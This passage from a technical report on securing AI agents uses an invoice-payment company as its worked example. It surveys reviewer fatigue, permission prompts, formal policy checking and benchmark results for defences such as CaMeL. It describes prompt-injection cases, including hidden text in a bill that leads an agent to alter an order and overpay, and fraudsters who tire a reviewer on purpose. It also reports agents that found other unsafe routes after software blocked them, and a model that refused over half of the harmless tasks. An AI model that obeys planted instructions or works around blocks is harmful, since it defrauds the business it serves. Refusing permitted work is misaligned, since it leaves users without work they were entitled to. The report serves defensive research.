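| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumed curve and that no human reviewers took part. The decline fits what happened to Anthropic's testers, but the starting point doesn't, because a fresh reviewer in the model catches everything.

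That assumption affects how much a limit on batches can help. With C at 25, a clerk would catch 99% of errors spread evenly over 30 payments, but only 32% of those spread over 300. If the clerk catches 17% of errors at the start, as the testers did, a short batch can't raise the rate anywhere near 99%. A daily limit for each clerk is still worth having, but the company can't assume that a rested clerk is reliable.

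An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. In one of Turan's simulations, the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and an attacker who first submitted 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of getting a malicious one approved. When the system sent 26%, the attack didn't work until the attacker had submitted about 100 harmless actions. The invoice plan has this weakness because it sends every unreadable bill to Maria. A fraudster could send her dozens of bad scans before the fraudulent bill. The company could limit how many questions one sender can cause in a day.

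### Commands and their effects

Reviewers also miss things that the approval prompt leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had deleted, damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt lacked the information needed for a sensible decision (some reports involved both).

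Those prompts showed the user a command without explaining what it would do. An agent might ask to run "cargo build", a routine command that turns source code into a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the same command can also read the user's private key and change their shell settings. Similarly, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code that file contains.

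The reports can't show how often approval fails. Most are complaints on GitHub, and people seldom write a complaint when a prompt has worked.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes and lists the files the agent has added, changed or deleted. The user keeps or discards the changes at the end. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agent itself noticed the damage from the list and undid it. In the other three, the user would have had to notice it. The agent still needs the user's permission to open a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak.

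PAY avoids the problem with hidden effects as long as the company's program generates the clerk's sentence from the record it will carry out. But a bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the clerk has to approve the batch before any money leaves.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A permission prompt can describe an action exactly and still leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice data into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send email, and the auditor is an approved recipient. Sending the file breaks the user's rule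 only because of the full data the agent put in it several steps earlier.

The invoice company could have this problem with just two operations if it let the agent correct typing errors in orders as well as pay bills that match their orders. Hidden text in a €9,000 bill could make the agent "correct" the order from €1,240 to €9,000 and then pay the bill. The agent is allowed to perform both operations, and a clerk who compared the payment with the bill and the order would find that all three amounts agree.

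Hossain and colleagues tested what a reviewer needs to see by having 80 unpaid volunteers approve or refuse requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. They assigned 20 volunteers to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
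|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original rule and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quotes the user's rule and shows exactly what the agent is about to do. It also has a sentence about the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data, with links to the events behind it. The reader then decides whether that breaks the rule.

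Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 39 to 29 out of 120 when the facts were also organised, but this difference could be due to chance. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either the log or the organised screen.

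Better screens take longer to read. At these speeds, a clerk would need about 17 minutes to review thirty requests with the last screen, compared with 8 minutes with the short description. People also refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, up from 10.

Those extra refusals matter more when bad requests are rare. If one payment in a thousand were bad and the study's rates still applied, switching from the short description to the last screen would stop one more bad payment in about every 3,200, but the clerk would also refuse about 190 more legitimate ones. That could still be worthwhile if a refusal only leads to a phone call. But the rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a bad request tend to stop looking for one.

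A short list of operations makes dangerous combinations easier to find in advance. If the invoice company adds order corrections to its five existing operations, the six operations form 36 ordered pairs, which a reviewer could check in an afternoon. The reviewer would easily notice the danger in correcting an order and then paying against it. With three steps, the number of combinations rises to 216. An agent that can run any shell command has no such list of operations to check.

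### Rules that say "ask"

People could avoid many prompts by making their decisions once, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day, in which it took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

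One group decided on every action as it came up. For the second group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided each time and 54% for those with the language model. After adjustment, the rule writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided each time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rule writers and the language-model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

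The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the unrequested actions led to prompts. Participants then approved 133 of the 199 they saw. Only 15 unrequested actions went ahead because of an "allow" rule.

People with rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, while people who decided on every action approved 40%. The group with rules may have felt that the rules already protected them, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan also recruited extra people for that group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. An approval wasn't necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have been happy to buy the $12 travel insurance.

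These results cast doubt on the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. Participants with the language model saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but they still approved 46% of the seven that were for actions nobody had requested. The session took only a few minutes, so it couldn't show the benefit of fewer prompts over a whole working day. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so the company shouldn't judge its own system by whether the clerk feels in control.

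A rule protects the invoice company only if it settles whether an action is allowed. The company's table of verdicts does this for 7 of the 12 payment cases and refers the other five to the clerk or to Maria. That is a higher share than in the experiment, where 26 of the 140 rules people wrote settled the matter. For each of the five remaining cases, the company should still ask what the clerk could learn that a program couldn't check. If the answer is nothing, it can replace the referral with a limit.

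### Approving a whole plan

Users seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests.

But people can reject a harmless plan for many reasons, such as preferring a different design or realising as they read that they forgot to mention a requirement. The 39% suggests that many users read a plan closely enough to disagree with it. Nobody had planted errors in these plans, though, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans users would accept.

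Two experiments with flawed plans are less encouraging. In the first, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and paying off a credit card. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and carried it out in a simulation. Three of its plans were flawed. Between 3% and 27% of the people in each group judged correctly whether those plans would work, compared with 75% to 97% for the other three. Participants apparently trusted most plans, whether or not they were flawed.

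About half of the participants could edit the plans, and their edits made the plans slightly worse on average, mostly by damaging ones that had been correct. Editing helped with the currency task, in which the agent had put two transactions into one step although it could carry out only one action per step. Of the participants who could edit that plan, 10% to 13% got the right result, compared with none of those who had to accept it unchanged. A stricter format would have prevented the error, because a PAY line has room for only one payment.

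The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Current agents make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people aren't necessarily better at finding the ones that remain, since a better model's flawed plans may well look more convincing.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to make people think harder about a plan. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some had to say what a step in the plan assumed, some had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed, and some had to do both. The rest only clicked "Proceed".

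None of the exercises was significantly better than the plain button at helping people catch the errors. Asking about assumptions had the best raw results, but it ranked below the button after the analysis adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Participants found doing both exercises the most helpful, though it didn't measurably improve their answers. The invoice company therefore has no proof that making the clerk answer questions about the plan would lead to a more careful review.

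### Comparing free and restricted formats

A restricted format can leave the clerk fewer decisions because a program handles the routine cases. It can also make the remaining decisions clearer. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that exact details help, at least compared with a vague description.

No experiment described so far shows that people catch more errors when an agent has to use such a format. The nearest evidence comes from research on formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a system must do. *STL* (2023) examined how well people, including some with no experience of formal logic, can check such statements for autonomous systems. It noted that many papers call formal specifications interpretable without establishing whether they are in practice.

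*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) describes an experiment in which people specified how to arrange objects in a box. They conveyed what they wanted better through demonstrations than in a formal language, even though statements in that language could be translated into English. Their own English descriptions often left things out too. The paper also cites earlier studies in which people had trouble interpreting formal specifications, with or without a translation.

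PAY is much simpler than those languages, and a clerk will have no trouble understanding it. But the clerk also has to notice when a payment doesn't match the bill, and a clearer sentence may not make that any easier.

The missing experiment would have people review the same tasks in free and in restricted language. The invoice company could run it on old bills with a few planted errors, such as a wrong amount, a second payment for the same bill and a supplier's account that had recently changed. One group of clerks would read the agent's own English description of each payment, and another would read the fixed sentence generated from the PAY line. A third group would read English descriptions cut to the length of that sentence, to separate the effect of the fixed form from the effect of shorter text. All three groups would have the same bills and orders.

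The company should count the errors caught and the correct payments refused, and measure the time taken. The planted errors should be rare, as errors are in real work, which makes the experiment slow. Each group would need about 120 planted errors, for example ten for each of 12 clerks, to distinguish a catch rate of 15% from one of 30%. In practice it would need somewhat more, because one clerk's decisions tend to resemble each other.

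The company should also count separately the errors that are possible only in English. For example, some clerks might miss a sentence in an English plan about emailing the supplier list to a stranger, an action PAY can't express. If clerks catch no more wrong amounts with PAY than with English, PAY's benefit comes from the actions it rules out, and the company would do better to tighten the grammar and the limits than to redesign the clerk's screen.

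## Reviewing the rules once and checking each plan by machine

A clerk who reads thirty PAY lines a day may still miss most of the bad ones. The company could instead have people agree on a policy, a short set of standing rules for which payments the agent may make, which it may not make, and which need a person's approval. A program would then check every plan against the policy, and people would need to review the policy again only when someone changed it.

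A program applies the same checks to the three-hundredth payment as to the first, and it can check paths through a plan that no run has taken yet. The best recent test is *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which checked agents' plans and actions by machine on 207 tasks with four models. No run broke a rule, and the agents completed more tasks within the rules than with any of the alternatives.

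### Six lines for the invoice agent

The company's table of verdicts has twelve cases for payments. Six rules give the same verdicts:

```
1  ALLOW   when supplier.approved
2  CLERK   when amount > 2500.00
3  CLERK   when supplier.new and amount > 500.00
4  MARIA   when supplier.new and amount > 2500.00
5  MARIA   when supplier.account_changed
6  FORBID  when supplier.disputed
           or (supplier.account_changed and amount > 2500.00)
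```

Line 1 has to match, or the program forbids the payment. If other lines match too, the program applies the strictest verdict. "New" means the company approved the supplier this year, and "account_changed" covers the past 30 days. The program looks up these facts in the company's records, so the agent can't supply them.

Hartmann Paper is an established supplier, so PAY(Hartmann Paper, 1240.00, 2026-12-15) matches only line 1 and goes out without anyone's approval. If Lindqvist Freight changed its bank account last week, a payment of €3,100 to it matches lines 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the program forbids it.

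The company can also check a plan before any bills arrive. Its existing plan pays whatever amount the quarantined model finds on a bill, to whichever supplier has the matching order. To find out whether this plan could make a payment that needs approval, the company can use an SMT solver. This is a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. The conditions are that the supplier has an open order, the amount is at most €9,999.99 and the policy's verdict isn't "allow". The solver soon finds an example, such as a payment of one cent to a supplier in a dispute, so the plan fails the check.

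Suppose the plan's author adds a condition in front of the payment:

```
        else if order.supplier.disputed
                or order.supplier.account_changed
                or found.amount > 2500.00
                or (order.supplier.new and found.amount > 500.00):
            ask_maria(bill.id, NEEDS_APPROVAL)
        else:
            PAY(order.supplier, found.amount, found.due)
            close_order(found.order)
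```

Now the solver proves that every payment that reaches the PAY line gets the verdict "allow". The plan passes, and the result holds whatever the bills contain, including hidden text, but it assumes that get_open_order returns only approved suppliers and reports their status correctly. A supplier's status could also change after the check, so the payment program should apply the policy again just before it pays.

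### A payment that nobody wanted

The solver can look for mistakes in the policy too. Someone describes a payment the company wouldn't want, and the solver searches for one that the policy allows. Suppose the finance department worries about fraudsters who talk their way onto the supplier list. It asks for a payment of more than €500 that needs no approval and goes to a supplier approved less than 30 days earlier. The solver might return this:

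```
Kestrel Supplies, approved 2026-12-30
PAY(Kestrel Supplies, 2500.00, 2027-01-04)    verdict: ALLOW
```

Kestrel stopped counting as "new this year" at midnight on New Year's Eve. The row in the original table has the same flaw, which a careful reader could easily have missed. The company can redefine "new" as "approved in the past 12 months". The solver can then confirm that the revised policy allows only what the old one allowed.

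People also misjudge their own edits. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes a rule that refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits the refusal to orders of more than 200 units. The rule is longer and may look stricter, but a customer who orders 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount. AWS has software that compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive.

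### Why this also needs a restricted language

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that guarantees of this kind need a policy written in a formal language with a precise meaning, and that the policy typically covers a well-defined set of actions. The invoice policy meets both conditions. If the agent could run any shell command, the rule "amount > 2500.00" could not be checked, because a command has no amount field. If either the rules or the plans could be arbitrary programs, the limits on what any rulebook can certify would apply again.

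In Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses, each rule permits or forbids a request, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". The paper *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) says the language was designed to express common access rules while being fast, safe and possible to analyze automatically. It describes the first goal as in tension with the other three. To meet those three, the designers gave up some expressiveness, so rules can't contain general loops or change any data.

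A program can translate any valid set of Cedar rules into conditions for a solver, which in principle can always reach an answer. If the solver finds no unwanted request, the rules allow none, and any it does find is one the rules would actually allow. Cutler and colleagues attribute this to Cedar's "controls on expressiveness". In their example applications, translating and solving took an average of 75 milliseconds.

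Cedar only gives a yes or no, so the invoice company would have to include any approval in the request and rewrite line 2 to forbid payments above €2,500 that lack one. The company would also have to watch for missing data because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error while it is deciding. If a supplier's record had no "disputed" field, Cedar would ignore line 6, and line 1 might let the payment through. Cedar's validator can catch most such mistakes in advance if the company gives it an accurate description of its data.

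AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (March 2026) announced Cedar policies for agents' tool calls. The checks run outside the agent, so a prompt injection that takes over the model can't switch them off.

Progent uses a solver to control changes to the policy while an agent works. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a narrow policy for each task, and the model may propose changes as it learns more. If the task is to pay Hartmann Paper, the first policy might allow payments only to Hartmann. Suppose a planted instruction then persuades the model to add Kestrel Supplies:

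1. The solver searches for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one wouldn't.
2. It finds a payment to Kestrel, so the change counts as an expansion.
3. The change waits for approval. If the solver had found nothing, the change would have taken effect at once.

On one prompt injection benchmark, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test assumed a careless user who approved every expansion. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval. The test used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

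### Rules about what happened earlier

The six lines apply to each payment separately. Some rules depend on the agent's earlier actions, and Invariant Labs, a security company, built an early language for them. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) applies rules to a trace, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. A rule describes a forbidden pattern, such as reading an email and later running code. Before each tool call, the analyser checks the trace for the pattern and raises an error if it finds a match.

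Blocking a forbidden call while a plan is running doesn't undo the steps before it. An analyser that has the whole plan can reject it before the first step runs. *ACE*, which Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes such a system. As in CaMeL, a language model writes the plan in restricted Python from the user's request alone, but it uses placeholders such as "EmailSender" instead of real tools. The system then replaces each placeholder with an installed app and checks where data could flow.

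The check uses labels. In one example, a plan loads the user's bank details and emails them. The bank details have the label "financial", but the email app has clearance only for "personal" data, so the analyser rejects the plan before it runs.

ACE's language allows "while" loops, so the analyser can't always determine how often a step will repeat. It treats every loop as one that could run any number of times and tracks only the labels. This lets it finish its check, but it may reject a plan that would never have leaked anything.

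In 1,054 prompt injection tests, no planted instruction made ACE run the attacker's app. ACE called the right app in 60% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models. But labels don't cover amounts, so this analysis would accept a €9,000 payment on a €1,240 bill.

### Plans that come with a proof

A supplier of proofs can do the hard work and leave the company with an easy check, just as checking a solved puzzle is easier than solving it. In *Guardians of the Agents*, an article in ACM Queue, the computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes this approach for AI agents. The model writes a plan as structured data, with each tool call as a named step, and nothing runs until a program has verified that the plan meets its conditions. The agent would supply the proof, although the article's examples rely on separate analysis tools.

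Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, work this out in detail. The agent attaches a proof to every tool call, and a gatekeeper program runs the call only if the proof is correct. For a daily budget of €20,000, the process would look like this:

1. The agent proposes a payment of €1,240.
2. The gatekeeper works out what the agent has to prove, which is that today's total will stay within €20,000 after this payment and any fees.
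3. The agent, or a separate proving program, writes the proof in Lean.
4. The gatekeeper checks the proof. If there is a mistake, it refuses the call and returns an error, and the agent can try again.

A policy engine has to reach a verdict itself, so its rules must be simple enough to decide on the spot. The gatekeeper only checks proofs, so a contract can contain any precise statement, but the agent may not find a proof in time, even for a safe action. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds for any agent, including a hostile one, but they leave tests of practical use to later work.

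Soteria checks the whole plan first and then each tool call. The model writes the plan as a set of stages, with conditions for moving between them. A verification program called Dafny tries to prove that every tool call gets valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. In one example, a plan cancels an airline reservation without checking whether the passenger has already flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it.

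With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best alternative. On a harder set of tasks involving files and documents, the figures fell to 18.6% and 11.6%. When Soteria checked the plan but not each call, two other models still broke the airline rules 12 and 22 times, probably because a language model carried out the plan and could depart from it.

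A verified plan also gives the agent a permitted route when the program blocks a call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which agents worked without such a plan. Software blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

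These systems offer different guarantees:

| Source | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Balunović and colleagues | The agent never completes a forbidden pattern | The rules cover every dangerous pattern, and any detectors they use are accurate |
| Cutler and colleagues | The solver's answers hold for every possible request | The request data is correct, and someone asks the right questions |
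| Shi and colleagues | The agent gains no new permission without approval | The first policy is right, and the approver is careful |
| Li and colleagues | Data never reaches an app without clearance for it | Every label is right |
| He, Desai and colleagues | No tool call breaks a listed rule | The rules are right, and the tools work as described |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | The contract's terms hold throughout the task | The tool descriptions are accurate, and the agent can't bypass the gatekeeper |

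### The alternative of a learned classifier

A classifier doesn't need a restricted language. It can check a shell command, an English email or a PAY line, and it may detect a danger that nobody thought to write a rule about, such as a bill whose wording sounds like a scam.

But a classifier's verdict is a prediction, so it can be wrong. Balunović and colleagues tested a 2024 prompt injection detector on five customer reviews. It flagged a harmless one that mentioned a token and passed one that told the agent to put the token into a web link. Five reviews show only that such errors happen, and newer classifiers are better. Anthropic's catches 89% of attacks, but an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would still have about a 69% chance of getting at least one through. Line 6 gives the same result on every attempt.

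The company can use both. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language in which some conditions are written in ordinary English and a language model decides whether they hold. The invoice company could add "send to Maria if the email seems suspicious" as a seventh line. Because the strictest verdict wins, a mistake by the model on that line could delay a payment but couldn't release one that the other six lines forbid.

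### When the policy is wrong

A program will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

Experts get short rules wrong too. Balunović and colleagues describe a rule that stops an agent from sending email after it has read a document with personal information, unless the recipient owns the document. The printed code raises an error when the recipient is the owner, so it blocks the email it should allow.

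In Meijer's example of an incomplete rule, a user asks an agent to delete two text files, and the agent plans to delete every text file. The plan satisfies the condition that those two files are gone afterwards. Meijer proposes stating that other files must stay unchanged, but adds this only to the description of the delete tool. The condition on the plan needs it too, because otherwise deleting every text file would still satisfy that condition.

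The Soteria results have a related weakness. He, Desai and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that their software enforced, so a count of zero was to be expected. While going over the results, they corrected some rules and added missing ones.

The best reply is that people can find and fix errors in a short policy. The three rule sets for Soteria had 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and each took a few hours to prepare. A correction to a rule applies to every later plan, whereas a clerk who catches one bad payment may miss the next. The solver helps by turning a rule into an example payment that people can argue about. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine similar software for contracts, which would show the parties a trip in which the flight and the hotel each satisfy the terms but the dates don't match.

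### When a model drafted the policy

Companies will want a language model to translate their existing instructions, and AWS already offers this. In a review, Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Current models may do better, and they rate most of the review's main findings as very uncertain.

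Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that rejects drafts with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that have no effect, but relies on another language model to check what the drafts mean. A draft that required the clerk's approval above €5,000 instead of €2,500 would pass all the formal checks.

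The invoice company has a better test, because its staff agreed on the table of verdicts before anyone wrote the rules. The solver can search for a payment for which the table and the draft rules give different verdicts. If it finds none, it doesn't matter who wrote the draft. A company without such a table has to read the rules itself and try them on old payments. It also has to settle the difficult cases, since ordinary users who write rules tend to put off the decision by choosing "ask".

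### Values that no rule mentions

Hidden text in Hartmann Paper's bill for €1,240 can still make the agent pay €2,500. The policy allows the payment because Hartmann is an established supplier and €2,500 is within its limit. Shi and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into favouring one product over other valid options.

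The company can look for such gaps by listing the fields of PAY and crossing out those that the rules restrict. No rule restricts the payment date, so the agent could pay every bill weeks early. The amount has a limit, but no rule compares it with the order. The company could add a line for the 2% limit on differences from the order.

Rules can use only facts that the company records, so none of them would stop the payment for the soaked paper, which the warehouse reported by email. The company could add a "received in good condition" field to its orders and have the policy require it, but then someone in the warehouse would have to fill it in truthfully.

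The company can lower the worst case for the harm that remains. The six lines already reduce the maximum that a batch of thirty payments can move without approval, from just under €300,000 to €75,000. A limit on the daily total would reduce it further, but Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the payment program would have to add up the day's payments and supply the total with each request.

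## What the agent can no longer do

The rules that keep the invoice agent from overpaying also prevent it from doing some useful work. It pays bills that match an open order and leaves the rest to Maria. An unrestricted agent could do some of her work, for example by asking Hartmann Paper for a missing order number or checking with the warehouse whether the paper arrived dry. The restricted agent has no operation for either. It may also do its remaining work less well, for example by giving up on a bill because of a typing error that an unrestricted agent would have noticed. Someone also has to build the operations, write the policy and review both before the agent can pay any bills.

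### Web tasks that fit a fixed program

Piet and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of what a fixed plan can cover. For each task in WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites, they asked whether someone could write a complete program in advance, using only the user's request and a description of the site's operations.

| Website | Tasks | Fixed program with no model calls | Fixed program with quarantined model calls |
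|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 192 | 154 (80%) | 38 |
| Encyclopedia | 23 | 2 (9%) | 21 |
| Discussion forum | 129 | 106 (82%) | 23 |
| Map | 128 | 101 (79%) | 27 |
| Code hosting | 204 | 185 (91%) | 19 |
| Shop administration | 184 | 151 (82%) | 33 |
| Total | 860 | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) |

No task needed a new plan partway through. The 161 tasks in the last column need a model to read something. One is to find the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots, and sellers describe slots in too many ways for an ordinary program to compare them. The invoice agent also belongs in this column, since a model has to find the amount on each bill. If a company banned quarantined calls, its agent could do none of this work.

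These are judgments about which programs could exist, and nobody ran an agent to test them. For each site, one of six annotators labelled the tasks, and then all six discussed the labels until they agreed, so there is no second set of independent labels to compare.

The bigger assumption is that every site has a complete, trustworthy interface. The forum's real interface has 16 operations and supports only about 43 of the forum's 129 tasks (33%). Even the code hosting site, which has hundreds of operations, lacks operations for some things a person can do by clicking. Piet and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is missing interfaces. The invoice company can add what is missing because it controls its own payment system, but anyone whose agent has to use other people's websites depends on the owners of those sites to do so.

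A task that fits a fixed program can also go wrong when the program runs. If a user asks for "furnture", the program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop. A step-by-step agent would see the empty result and correct the spelling. The compiler can ask the user about doubtful words beforehand, or write a second search into the program, but each extra branch gives the reviewer more to read.

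### Work that resists a plan

Suppose the payment program rejects a third of Tuesday's batch and the company asks an agent to find out why. The agent reads the error log and suspects that a supplier has changed its name. The supplier list shows no change, so the agent checks last week's software update and finds that someone changed the date format. Each step depends on the result of the one before. If every step had ten possible results, a plan written in advance would need 10,000 paths to cover four steps.

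The company could write a short program that gets a command from a model and runs it, then repeats this up to fifty times. The program has a fixed structure and always stops, but a reviewer who approved it would be approving whatever commands the model produced. Research presents the same difficulty, because what the agent finds in one document affects which document it needs to read next.

Programming agents also need to read documentation written by strangers. If they see it only in a strict format, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest, they lose the explanations and examples, which are often what a programmer needs most.

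Sometimes an agent learns its next step from somebody else's instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in first or a bank's email with a one-time code to enter. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks that all contain a helpful instruction like this and require the agent to change its plan. They argue that older tests made fixed plans look better than they are. In AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, only 6 of 97 tasks need planning along the way.

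These are the shares of AgentDyn tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Protection | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 52% | 60% | 10% |
| CaMeL (complete plan in advance) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent (permissions that can change during the task) | 7% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| DRIFT (initial plan, with a validator that can allow departures) | 30% | 37% | 33% | 12% |

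The zeros are less surprising given that the benchmark consists entirely of tasks chosen to defeat a fixed plan and that the models are old. A better planner might expect a login page and write a branch for it, much as the plans by Foerster and colleagues allow for cookie banners. The test also required agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so they could not hand the awkward cases to someone like Maria.

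Filters that look for planted instructions did badly for a different reason. With two of the three that Li, Wen and colleagues tested, every model completed fewer than 12% of the tasks, because the filters couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones. The invoice company would face this problem if Hartmann Paper emailed to say that its bills were now on a supplier portal, since a fraudster could send the same message.

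None of the WebArena tasks needs replanning, while all of the AgentDyn tasks do. These figures reflect how people chose the tasks, so they don't measure how often real work needs replanning.

Replanning may well be common in the work that companies now give to agents. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported in November 2026 that public models can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the newer tasks are harder and have answers that can be checked. METR's tasks are largely software work, and it doesn't report how many need replanning. But a programmer working for 27 hours would very likely have a test fail and change what they do next as a result.

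### Task success with and without restrictions

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the newest results on how much worse an agent restricted by CaMeL performs on tasks that a plan can cover. They tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which a lead agent passes jobs to specialists, using two benchmarks. One has 112 tasks about industrial equipment, after they removed 29 that nobody could complete as written. The other is a version of AgentDojo with 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks.

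Protecting each agent separately leaves a gap. The lead agent may handle a supplier's text safely as data, then paste it into its instructions to the next agent, which obeys it. "Multi-CaMeL" closes the gap by sending instructions and outside data separately. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present:

| Model | Equipment tasks, unrestricted | Equipment tasks, CaMeL | Equipment tasks, multi-CaMeL | Office tasks, unrestricted | Office tasks, CaMeL | Office tasks, multi-CaMeL |
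|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 67% | 68% | 91% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 82% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 64% | 48% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 55% | 51% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64% | 21% | 27% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

Fable 5's figures for the office tasks cover only the 45 that it never refused. It refused more than half of the harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised a well-known security test.

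The two strongest models lost between 7 and 21 percentage points under multi-CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 lost 33 points on one benchmark and 54 on the other. Better models seem to write plans that cover more cases. The losses weren't consistent across task types, since Fable 5 lost more on the equipment tasks and GPT-5.5 lost more on the office tasks. With about 100 tasks per test, most of these percentages could be off by 6 to 10 points.

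Most of the failures happened because the agent committed to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes it needed an extra step that became obvious only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the lead agent's program continued without accounting for the difference. The invoice plan could fail in the same way if an order lookup returned last year's order instead of reporting that there was no matching order.

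In exchange, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to zero. Nearly all of that improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the protection lowered its task success by about 21 points without preventing any attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a zero on this benchmark doesn't mean immunity, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and participants in a large public contest found attacks that worked on every leading model tested.

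Other designs give up less, or at least appear to:

- **ACE**, the system by Li and colleagues that checks where a plan's data can flow, got the right final result in 80% to 95% of cases on three sets of tool-use tasks with GPT-4.1. They report no unrestricted agent for comparison, so the loss is unknown.
- **CaMeL for computer screens** keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, according to Foerster and colleagues. Some small open models did better with a plan than without one, by up to 19%, perhaps because they are poor at deciding as they go.
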